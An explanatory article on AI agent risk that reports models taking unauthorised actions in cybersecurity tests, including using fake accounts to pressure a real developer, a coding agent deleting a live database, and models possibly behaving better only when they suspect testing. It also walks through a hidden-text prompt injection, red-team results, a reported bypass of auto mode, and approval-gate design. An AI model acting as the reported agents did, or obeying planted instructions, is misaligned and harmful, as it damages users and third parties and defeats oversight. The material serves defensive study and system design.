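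This complicates the company's statement in March that it did not see misalignment in practice. That statement concerned agents with goals of their own, while these models were pursuing the goal the testers had set. Their behaviour falls between overreach and misalignment in the strict sense. It is also harder to correct than an honest mistake, because the models went ahead despite evidence that the targets were real.

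In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 acted without authorisation far more often. AISI gave the model a capture-the-flag task and deliberately left internet access on. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

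In cybersecurity tests, Claude models showed serious out-of-bounds behaviour at measured rates of one in 23,500 and one in five. The lower rate covers a mixture of models and tasks, including any run in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. The higher rate covers a single model with open access. The difference shows how strongly such rates depend on the model and its opportunities to misbehave. Neither rate applies to a programmer using a released model with its safeguards on.

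### Newer models and the suspicion of being tested

Newer models seem to take unauthorised actions less often, but the evidence is hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, and that newer models behaved better. The two organisations disagree about the reason, which may be better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. If the models behaved better because they were aware of being evaluated, they may not do so in ordinary use.

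A short calculation shows why this matters. Let s be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, a the rate of bad actions in those runs, and b the rate in the other runs. The test measures the average:

r = s × a + (1 − s) × b

A user whose work arouses no suspicion faces the rate b. Suppose, for illustration, that r is 3% and s is 95%. If suspicion has no effect on behaviour, b is also 3%. If the model misbehaves only when it suspects nothing, b is 0.03 ÷ 0.05, or 60%, which is the mathematical upper limit. We can't rule out a value of b well above 3% from the test score alone.

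Looking only at runs in which the model never mentions being tested would help, but there may be few of them, and a model may suspect a test without saying so. The tasks in those runs may also be unusual in other ways.

A model that suspects it is being tested may hold back if it thinks testers are grading its restraint, but it may attack more freely if it thinks its targets are fake. The models in Anthropic's four incidents had been told that nothing around them was real, and they gave too little weight to signs that their targets were real. A coding agent can make the same mistake outside a test. The PocketOS agent, by its own account, deleted a live database because it assumed it was working only in staging.

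## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Unlike the accidents described so far, a prompt injection is a deliberate attack, in which someone plants instructions in text the agent reads. If the model follows them, the harness does what the attacker wants, using the user's access. Willison worries about this more than about agents that accidentally delete the wrong files.

### How a web page can redirect an agent

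Suppose a user asks an agent to collect pancake recipes from the web and save them in a file. One recipe page contains an instruction for AI assistants to name the file "waffles". The instruction is in white text on a white background, so human visitors don't notice it.

1. The model asks for the page, and the harness fetches it.
2. The harness adds the page's text to the prompt, after the user's request.
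3. The model predicts what should come next from everything in the prompt. If it treats the hidden line as an instruction, it returns a tool call that writes a file named "waffles".
4. The harness compares the call with its rules. The user has allowed the agent to write files in this folder, so the harness runs the call.

This prank is harmless, but an attacker could use the same route to make the agent email a private document or install a program. In the last step, the harness receives an ordinary call from the user's agent, with no record of who suggested the file name.

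Security researchers call this an indirect injection because the instruction arrives in content that someone else wrote. In a direct injection, the person typing to the model tries to override the developer's rules. Indirect injection is the main threat to people who use agents for their own work, since they have no reason to attack their own agents.

The user may not find out afterwards either. He and Zharmagambetov (2026) report on a large public competition in which participants tried to make agents take harmful actions without any sign of them in the final reply. Users tend to read only that reply, so a message saying that the recipes are saved would satisfy most of them, whatever else the agent had done.

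### Why a database can separate data from commands

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an influential account of why prompt injection is hard to fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack that programmers know how to prevent.

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and may be able to read or alter the whole database. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database can then treat the text only as a name, whatever it contains.

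A language model has no equivalent of the blank. It receives a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next token. Harnesses label the parts of a prompt, such as the user's message or a tool's output, but the model processes those labels as tokens too. Training can make it more likely to follow instructions in one part than in another, but nothing enforces the difference.

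David C lists three defences that researchers are working on: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise genuine instructions, and marking which text is data. In David C's view, all three try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction. Blocking suspicious phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

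SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. It became rare only after a decade of break-ins led to safer defaults. David C warns of a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

### The confused deputy

Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when an outsider tricks it into misusing its own access. Suppose an office print service can open every file on a server, and an employee who isn't allowed to read the payroll file asks the service to print it. The service checks its own permissions and prints the file, so the employee can read the payroll without breaking into anything.

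A programmer can fix this service by making it check the employee's permissions instead of its own. The fix works because each print request comes from one identifiable person.

Like the print service, an agent has the user's access and handles text from strangers, but the repair is much harder to apply. The model produces a tool call from the whole prompt, and the harness cannot reliably tell whether the user's words or the web page's led to it. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a complete fix.

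David C suggests judging the possible impact by imagining that the attacker can use the agent's tools directly. If an agent can only search a recipe collection, the worst result is a bad recipe. A coding agent with a shell and the programmer's login keys could do roughly what an intruder at the programmer's keyboard could. David C says a task may be a poor use for a language model if the organisation cannot accept the risk that remains after adding protections.

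### Training models to resist

Developers have nevertheless made models much harder to hijack, mainly by training them on attacks. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes how the target responds and revises its approach. OpenAI trains its products on these attacks and says they helped cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the company's hardest direct-injection test by a factor of six.

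According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, OpenAI's AI attacker, GPT-Red, found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. A published attack success rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model. In one trial, GPT-Red manipulated an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changing prices and cancelling other customers' orders.

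The newest models resist even GPT-Red most of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which reduced failures by a factor of about 18. OpenAI also retired two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model on an external test of indirect injection.

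Training a model on more attacks doesn't always make it more resistant. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used two automated tools to attack the same small model, then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. The first tool produced 7,132 successful attacks and the second 4,282. When the researchers tried new attacks on 40 difficult tasks, the strongest attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11.

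Forty tasks is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers' explanation is that once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it keeps rewording it, so the model receives thousands of versions of a few tricks and remains vulnerable to others. Scores from a company's own attack tool, even an excellent one, therefore warrant caution. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by also having outside firms test its models.

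### The July 2026 test of Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic commissioned the evaluation company Trajectory Labs to compare two complete products, Claude Code and Codex, in their current versions as of 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 indirect-injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or stealing login details.

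Anthropic published the results in August:

| Model and mode | Successful attacks | Approximate number out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% for each model | 0 for each model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% | 137 |

In auto mode and Auto-review, a second model checks the agent's actions. Auto mode also screens tool results for signs of injection. With these protections off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts.

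The result is therefore better evidence that the Claude models resist these attacks than that auto mode stops them. Even if auto mode had no effect, and each attempt independently had a 0.09% chance of success, there would be about a 14% chance that all 2,160 attempts failed. Auto-review made a much clearer difference in Codex, where it stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that succeeded with full access.

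The comparison between the companies is less reliable. Anthropic paid for the test and published the results to support a change to its product. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks were new to all the models compared, but were not made specifically for any of them. The test also used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and has since replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with stronger models.

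### Newer results

Tests since then show large improvements, but their results differ widely. OpenAI ran 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan against GPT-6 Astra and measured the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* instead hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, just as model developers have an interest in low attack success rates. The figure below for GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

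| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct attacks | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Trajectory Labs, with Auto-review | 5.83% | No result |
| Trajectory Labs, full access | 19.03% | No result |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| PromptArmor, office tasks | 33.3% | 7.6% |
| Simulated message board | 52% | 0% |

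In the last test, OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task. The agent could also read a message board where posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% is weak evidence about ordinary use.

GPT-6 Astra resisted injections better than GPT-5.6 Sol in every test that covered both. Reported success rates for injections against GPT-5.6 Sol range from one in 2,000 to one in two. No single figure is the model's true rate, because the tests differ in their attacks, tasks, protections and number of attempts.

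The contrast is even sharper for Claude Opus 5. Trajectory Labs recorded no successful attacks against it in auto mode, while PromptArmor recorded a 10.0% attack success rate. PromptArmor also measured 10.0% for the newer Claude Fable 5.2, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate on the list, at 2.4%, and Grok 4.5 had the highest, at 91.4%. The margins for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap, so the test does not show which is safer.

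### What zero successes prove

A test with no successful attacks does not establish a success rate of zero. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of n independent attacks all failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts against one model all failed, which puts the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 0.4%. If the true rate were any higher, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of resisting every attempt.

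However, the 720 attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. An attack that fails once will often fail again when the model, page and task are the same. If all ten runs of a scenario always have the same result, the test has only 72 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 4%.

The truth probably lies between these extremes. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is r, the test is equivalent to about 720 ÷ (1 + 9r) independent trials. A correlation of 0.5 would make it equivalent to 131 trials and put the bound at about 2.3%. We cannot estimate r from the results, because every run had the same outcome.

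These bounds also apply only to attacks like the 72 in the test. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack on auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it worked 80% of the time. Trajectory Labs had not tested this attack, so its reported success does not contradict the zero in the test.

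### Average-case and adversarial risk

Suppose that of 1,000 kinds of attack, 999 never work and one works 80% of the time for an attacker who finds it. Tests that draw attacks at random will measure an average success rate of 0.08%. A test that includes 72 of the kinds has about a 93% chance of missing the one that works and measuring a success rate of zero.

An agent's average error rate is the right measure of the risk from its own mistakes, because no one is choosing situations to confuse it. A user can estimate that risk from how often each situation arises and how often the agent gets it wrong. With prompt injection, an attacker chooses the situation, so the relevant measure is the success rate of the best attack a determined person can find, which may be hundreds of times higher than the average.

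Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An attacker can spread these attempts across many targets, for example by sending one email to 1,000 people whose agents read their mail, and may not care which agent follows the instructions. Each recipient faces a one in 1,000 risk, which many would accept for a useful tool, but the attacker has a better than even chance of hijacking at least one agent.

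Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same text to copies of the same model will often produce the same failure, which makes the 63% too high. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. In an experiment that Zorz describes, researchers retrained two small models with an improved method, after which standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that kept rewriting their instructions for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks. The researchers had picked those tasks because simple attacks had worked on them against an unprotected model, so adaptation accounts for only part of the increase.

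David C recommends that organisations log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and early attempts may leave traces. Logging works less well for widely sold agents, because an attacker can subscribe to the same product, practise on a private computer, and send the victim only the version that works.

The low share of irreversible tool calls offers little reassurance about injection, because the attacker chooses what goes wrong. If ordinary mistakes fall on tool calls at random, few will hit an irreversible one. But someone who hijacks an agent can target such a call directly, for example by having the agent send out a password.

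### Whether training can solve the problem

David C wrote that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. OpenAI took a similar view the same month, saying that injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in ITPro). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses automated attackers to find and repair weaknesses in its browser agent.

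Injection success rates have fallen a long way since then. After the Trajectory Labs result, someone on the Anthropic side joked that the company should have announced the defeat of the "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication that makes injection most dangerous. Willison, who quoted the remark, replied cautiously that he would love to believe it.

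The falling rates show that training helps, which David C did not deny. The NCSC argument is that training cannot guarantee protection. A parameterised query works for every possible input because of how the database handles that input. A trained model only tends to ignore planted instructions, and no number of passed tests can guarantee that it always will. This is true of current models even at an attack success rate of 0.21% or 0.01%, but it might not hold for a future model that processed instructions and data separately.

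A model could in principle resist every attack anyone tries, even though nobody could prove in advance that it would. No current model is known to do this. PromptArmor's attacks had some success against all 22 models on its list, and Rehberger reported a way past auto mode within weeks.

OpenAI's comparison with scams suggests a more practical standard. Companies employ people even though fraudsters fool some of them, so an agent that is harder to fool than a careful employee might be safe enough for the same work. But an attack that works on a model may work on every copy of it until the developer responds, whereas employees may not all fall for the same trick. Even if agents were as hard to fool as people on average, many could therefore still fail at once.

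Limits outside the model can rule out particular harms even if planted text can still confuse the model. An agent with no access to a password cannot leak it, however persuasive the planted text is. For this reason, David C puts more weight on ordinary software that restricts an agent's actions than on keeping malicious text away from the model. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

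## How an approval gate works

Approval gates are among the most common limits enforced outside the model. Wang and colleagues found them in 15 of the 21 production systems they examined. To build a gate, a developer has to choose which actions to hold for approval. The harness has to keep each held action intact until a person decides, which may take seconds or weeks.

### Sorting actions by reversibility and impact

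An agent that asked about every file it read would save its user little work. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, classify actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong. Applied to four common actions, the sorting might look like this:

| | Little damage if wrong | Great damage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Edit a source file that git tracks: run | Change a live website's settings, with the old ones saved: usually ask |
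| Irreversible | Delete a temporary file: usually run | Send a payment: ask or forbid |

Reversibility alone does not make an action safe. Someone can restore a website's old settings in a minute, but by then the site may have turned away an hour of orders.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends a stricter baseline than most coding agents use. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets an agent read without approval but requires one reviewer's approval even for low-risk changes. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, sometimes from several reviewers. Under the guidance, an action's risk level also depends on circumstances such as the time of day or an unusual number of requests. Ordinary code makes the final decision on the risk level, because an attacker's text could cause a language model to label a dangerous action as low-risk.

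Codex decides which actions need approval mainly by location. By default, it can read, edit and run commands inside the project folder, but it asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network (OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*). Location is a rough substitute for impact, since the project folder may hold the only copy of something valuable. Codex partly allows for this by checking at launch whether the folder is under version control, such as git, and recommending read-only access if it isn't. It also keeps the project's git history read-only by default, which protects the copies needed to undo the agent's edits.

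For tools from other companies, Codex relies on labels. If a tool is labeled "destructive", Codex always asks the user before using it, even if the tool is also labeled read-only. This helps only when the tool's author has applied the label. Users can change how often Codex asks by choosing one of three policies OpenAI describes: under `untrusted`, Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set; under `on-request`, it asks when it needs to leave the sandbox; and under `never`, it does not ask.

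### Deny, ask and allow rules

Permission rules let users and companies adjust this sorting. An allow rule lets an action run, an ask rule holds it for approval, and a deny rule blocks it. At OpenAI, for example, Codex may view proposed code changes on GitHub without asking, needs approval for unfamiliar web domains, and may not contact the text-sharing site pastebin.com (OpenAI, 2026).

Two rules can match the same action, so their order matters. Suppose a user allows every git command but wants to approve `git push`, which sends changes to a shared server:

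| Product | How it resolves the conflict | Result for `git push` |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Checks deny rules, then ask, then allow | Asks |
| Codex | Applies the strictest matching rule | Asks |
| Docker's agent | Checks deny rules, then allow, then ask | Runs |

Anthropic explains that in Claude Code the first matching rule decides, even if another rule is more specific. If a company denies all `aws` commands, which control Amazon's cloud services, an exception for the harmless `aws s3 ls` has no effect. Codex follows a similar principle, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. With this approach, mistakes in the rules tend to block or delay too much, which the user soon notices. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, uses an order that produces fewer prompts, so it advises users to narrow or remove an allow rule where they want confirmation. A user who copies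 rules from Claude Code to Docker's agent could lose an approval prompt without noticing.

One line can also contain several commands. For example, `git add . && rm -rf /` prepares files for saving and then tries to erase everything on the computer. Claude Code and Codex both split this line and check each part, so permission for `git add` does not cover the deletion. Codex splits only simple scripts and treats a more complicated one as a single command, which the rule for `git add` does not match. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user about any command it cannot fully parse.

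Users create many rules by answering approval prompts. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about `npm test`, the harness saves a rule that applies to every later session in that project, but permission to edit files expires when the session ends. Codex can propose a rule when it asks for approval, and OpenAI tells users to check the wording carefully before accepting.

AWS points out that with a saved rule, a person exercises judgement when granting permission rather than when the agent acts. It recommends tying each grant to a specific command, pattern of arguments or resource, and advises against grants that cover a whole type of operation without limits. Wang and colleagues warn that such permissions tend to accumulate, and found no product with a principled way to narrow them.

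### Why a command's text does not determine its effect

A rule checks only a command's text, which may not reveal what the command will do, as the `$HOME` deletions showed. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration currently defines as its tests, so a user who permanently allows it also allows whatever the configuration defines later. File paths can mislead in the same way. UT Austin shows students a path that appears to be inside the project folder but leads through links to payroll data outside it.

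Better pattern matching would not fully solve this. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether running it will have a particular effect, such as deleting a file. Even if a harness could predict the effect, it might not be able to determine whether the user wanted it. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting all the `.tmp` files in a project, which may be unsafe because some people keep things they need in temporary files.

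Anthropic calls rules that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". It says that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces, but is not a security boundary around the program. It recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold however the command is written.

Claude Code matches commands to rules cautiously where it can. For example, some commands begin by changing a setting that other programs will read. An allow rule applies to such a command only if the setting is on a list of safe ones, while a deny rule applies whatever the setting is. Text rules can therefore still remove prompts for routine commands and stop the ordinary form of a dangerous one.

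### When asking is worth the cost

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action, L the loss if a wrong action runs, and c the loss from asking the reviewer, including the delay.

- Running the action at once has an expected cost of p × L.
- Asking first has an expected cost of p × (1 − d) × L + c, because the reviewer misses some errors.

Asking is better when the second cost is lower than the first, which simplifies to:

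p × d × L > c

Suppose that p is 1%, L is $2,000 and c is $1. A reviewer who catches half of all wrong actions prevents an average loss of $10 per request, for a net benefit of $9. A reviewer who catches only 5% prevents an average loss of $1, which only equals the cost of asking.

These illustrative values show how the answer changes with the action:

| Action | p | L | Loss prevented per request at d = 50% | At d = 5% |
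|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that git tracks | 2% | $5 | $0.05 | $0.005 |
| Email a customer | 1% | $500 | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| Delete a live database | 0.1% | $1,000,000 | $500 | $50 |

If each approval request costs $1, the harness should never request approval for the edit and should always request it for the database action. It should request approval for the email only if the reviewer pays attention. The formula accounts for reversibility and impact through L, which is the damage left after any repair plus the cost of the repair.

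L should include losses to other people, because a user who considers only their own losses will ask too rarely. When the PocketOS agent deleted the company's database, car rental firms and their customers bore some of the loss, although none of them could have approved or refused the action.

The formula treats each request separately, but people who face many requests may pay less attention to each. A trivial prompt may therefore weaken the review of other requests, in addition to taking a few seconds to answer. If a stream of trivial prompts lowered d from 50% to 40%, the expected loss from each $2,000 action in the first example would rise by $2 (1% × 10% × $2,000).

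Reviewers also refuse some correct actions. If f is the chance that a reviewer refuses a correct action and B is the action's value, asking costs an extra (1 − p) × f × B. With p at 1%, f at 2% and B at $50, that is about $0.99, which nearly doubles the original $1 cost.

A second reviewer can be worthwhile for expensive mistakes. If the first catches half the wrong actions and the second independently catches half of the rest, the second prevents another $5 of expected loss in the $2,000 example. The benefit shrinks if each assumes the other has checked carefully.

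The hardest value to supply is p, because an average error rate does not apply when an attacker may have written something the agent has read. For actions that would do great harm if an attacker directed them, a developer can always require approval.

### Horvitz's two thresholds

This way of deciding when software should ask is much older than LLM agents. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) discusses interfaces in which either the user or the software can begin an action. It describes LookOut, an experimental assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing.

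Horvitz gave each choice one value for when the user wants the action and another for when the user does not. If P is the probability that the user wants it, the expected value of acting is:

P × value if wanted + (1 − P) × value if unwanted

Asking and doing nothing have expected values of the same form. Suppose the values are:

| Choice | User wants the action | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
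| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With these numbers, the software should do nothing when P is below about 14%, act when P is above 87.5%, and ask in between. At each threshold, the two neighbouring choices have equal expected value.

The three choices correspond closely to deny, ask and allow rules. The formula p × d × L > c describes the upper threshold, where acting becomes better than asking. Since p is 1 − P, the harness should act without asking only when:

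P > 1 − c ÷ (d × L)

For the $2,000 action with a reviewer who catches half the errors, this threshold is 99.9%, so an agent that is right 99% of the time should still ask. With a reviewer who catches only 5%, the threshold falls to 99% because asking prevents fewer errors, even though the action is no safer. Horvitz's value for asking could include the user's mistakes, but the paper has no separate term for them like d.

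LookOut calculated its thresholds from these values, but users could also set the thresholds directly. Horvitz noted that a threshold set by hand still implies a judgement about benefits and drawbacks. Permission rules imply a similar judgement. Someone who lets an agent run `npm test` without approval has decided, perhaps without thinking about it, that catching the errors an approval prompt would catch is not worth the interruption.

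Horvitz found that people wanted more time with a long message before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If a busy user didn't answer, the assistant withdrew. A coding agent's prompt appears when the model proposes an action, even if the user is concentrating on something else.

### What happens during the pause

Suppose a customer service agent proposes a $400 refund on Friday evening and the manager who must approve it returns on Monday. The gate could work like this:

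```text
hold(call):
    save the session's state
    request = {id, tool, exact arguments, expiry time}
    store the request and notify the approver
    answer = wait for a decision or the expiry time

    if the answer is "reject", or there is none:
        log this, tell the model the call did not run, and stop
    if the answer is "edit":
        use the approver's arguments and check the rules again

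    if the call differs from the one the approver accepted: stop
    if relevant conditions have changed: ask again
    if request.id has already run: stop

    run the call and record request.id as done
    log the approver, time, arguments and result
```

Omitting a step can cause trouble even if the manager makes the right decision:

| Missing step | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Save the state | The server restarts on Saturday and the request disappears |
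| Record the exact arguments | The manager approves $400, but the model writes the call again with $4,000 |
| Notify the approver | The request sits in a queue that nobody opens |
| Set an expiry time | The manager finds the request and approves it months later |
| Recheck conditions | A colleague refunded the customer on Sunday, so the customer gets the money twice |
| Run only once | The connection fails after the bank accepts the refund, and the harness sends it again |
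| Log the decision | Nobody can establish who approved the refund |

Developers rarely write all of this themselves. LangChain, a company that makes open-source software for building agents, provides a function that saves an agent's state and waits indefinitely for an answer. When the answer arrives, the program restarts the current step from the beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. If that code sent the customer a message, the customer will receive it twice. LangChain therefore advises developers to put such actions after the pause or make them idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect.

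*Human-in-the-loop patterns*, from the cloud company Cloudflare, describes an approval gate for a model that writes a short program to call several tools. When a call needs approval, the system records the exact tool and arguments, then stops the program. After approval, it runs the same program again but supplies the saved results of calls that have already finished, so only the approved call and those after it take effect.

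The approver also needs enough information to make a decision, since a review of the proposed action alone can become a formality. AWS recommends storing the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, the data behind it and the possible consequences, and making the important facts easy to find. Approvers need to treat the agent's reasoning with some caution, however, because a hijacked agent may give a convincing explanation for a harmful call.

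LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* lists four decisions a reviewer can make: approve, edit, reject and respond. "Respond" is for answering questions from the agent, which treats the answer as a successful result. If a manager used it to refuse a refund, the refund would not go out, but the model might continue as if it had. LangChain also warns that if a reviewer makes large changes to a call, the model may reconsider its approach and run the tool more than once.

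A mistake in the rechecking step can let a rejected action run. LangChain lets developers set conditions for holding a tool call for review, and it checks them again when the agent resumes. Suppose a company holds refunds only outside office hours. The agent proposes one at 8:55, and the manager rejects it at 9:05, after the office has opened. The refund no longer meets the condition for review, so the software ignores the rejection and the refund runs. LangChain tells developers to write conditions that always give the same result for the same call.

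A safer design keeps the original requirement for approval and rechecks only the facts that could make the action wrong. LangChain recommends rereading prices, stock levels or policies after a long pause. If a company manages approvals in a separate system, the agent should look up the decision there instead of treating the message that resumes it as permission. Any change to the request needs a new approval.

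Running an action exactly once is difficult. If the connection fails after the harness sends a refund, it may be unclear whether the bank received it. Retrying could pay the refund twice, but giving up could leave it unpaid. The usual solution is to include the request's identifier so that the bank can ignore a repeat. The approval screen can also cause duplicates. In one of LangChain's modes, if a reviewer submits several answers together and one is invalid, the other tools may run while their requests still appear pending. If the reviewer answers those requests again, the tools run twice.

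When nobody answers an approval request, AWS recommends passing it to someone else or falling back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. Cloudflare's example sends a reminder after four hours and contacts a manager after 24.

Finally, AWS advises logging the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, and the times of the notification and response. The log is reliable only if the application verifies the reviewer's identity. In Cloudflare's sample approval page, the Approve button sends the name "admin" no matter who clicks it. A developer who copied the sample without adding proper logins would have a log of every approval that didn't show who approved each one.

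### Approving an action, a plan or a finished change

The gate described so far holds one action at a time. A person can also approve a plan before the agent starts, or the finished work before it takes effect.

| What the person approves | What the person can judge | What the person may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | The exact command or arguments | Harm from a series of actions that each look harmless |
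| A plan | The goal and the main steps | Details the agent settles later |
| A finished change | The actual result | Effects outside the work under review |

Approving actions one at a time suits a small number of consequential calls. Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS service for building agents, can show the user the name and arguments of a proposed function call, which the user then approves or rejects. It can also pass the call to the developer's application, which can check it, change it or show it to someone. AWS recommends both options when the person using the agent is also the approver.

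When someone else must approve an action, AWS offers a workflow that pauses and issues a token, a code that identifies the waiting task. An approval application shows the request to the reviewer, then returns the token with the decision. Cloudflare's workflow is similar and can pause an entire task, such as paying an expense claim, for months. The reviewer decides whether to pay the claim, which may be easier than judging the individual database calls that carry out the payment.

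Claude Code's plan mode applies the gate to a whole plan instead of a single action. According to Anthropic, the user can edit the plan, then approve it and continue in auto mode, approve it and review each edit by hand, or ask for a better one. After approval, the chosen permission mode, not the plan's text, controls what the agent may do, so approving a plan to "clean up the test folder" would not itself prevent an edit outside that folder.

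If a task involves 40 actions and each approval costs $1, approving them separately costs $40, while reading a plan carefully might cost $5. Someone reading the plan can catch a wrong goal before the agent starts work, but will miss any error that appears only in the commands, such as a variable that points to the wrong folder.

Reviewing finished changes works well for code because programmers already do it. They make changes in a separate branch, then submit a pull request to ask others to approve merging the work into the shared version. OpenAI advises treating Codex's changes the same way, by running relevant tests and reading the differences between the old and new files. The approval gate is then at the merge, and the many edits before it need no approval.

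Reviewing code changes after an agent makes them works only if their effects stay in the branch until the review. An email can't be held for review once it is sent, so a person has to review the draft. A pull request shows the reviewer what changed in the project, but not what the agent did elsewhere on the computer.

The three levels can be combined. A programmer might approve a plan, let the agent edit freely in a branch, hold any command that reaches a live system, and review the result before merging it.

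### Signed approval for payments

An approval can also be evidence for people outside the user's system. A shop that receives an order from an agent needs to know whether a customer authorised it. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to provide this evidence, with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal (PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*).

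AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user permitted. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. If the user is present, the merchant first signs a record of the exact order. The user then reviews and approves that order on a trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code without a language model. Each mandate contains a hash of the merchant's record, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the price by even a cent.

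If the user will not be present, the process has more steps. Suppose someone wants an agent to buy running shoes for at most $120:

1. The user signs "open" mandates that state the limits and identify the agent's signing key. The specification recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The agent finds a pair for $110, and the merchant signs a record of that order.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for this exact order and sends them with the user's open ones.
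4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the Payment Mandate against the limits before releasing a payment credential. The merchant does the same with the Checkout Mandate before completing the sale.
5. Signed receipts record whether the merchant and its payment processor accepted the mandates.

An open mandate resembles an approved plan, except that ordinary code outside the agent checks the final purchase against the user's limits, so the agent cannot exceed those limits just by misreading them. Earlier descriptions of AP2 call the user's conditions an Intent Mandate and the approval of a specific basket a Cart Mandate.

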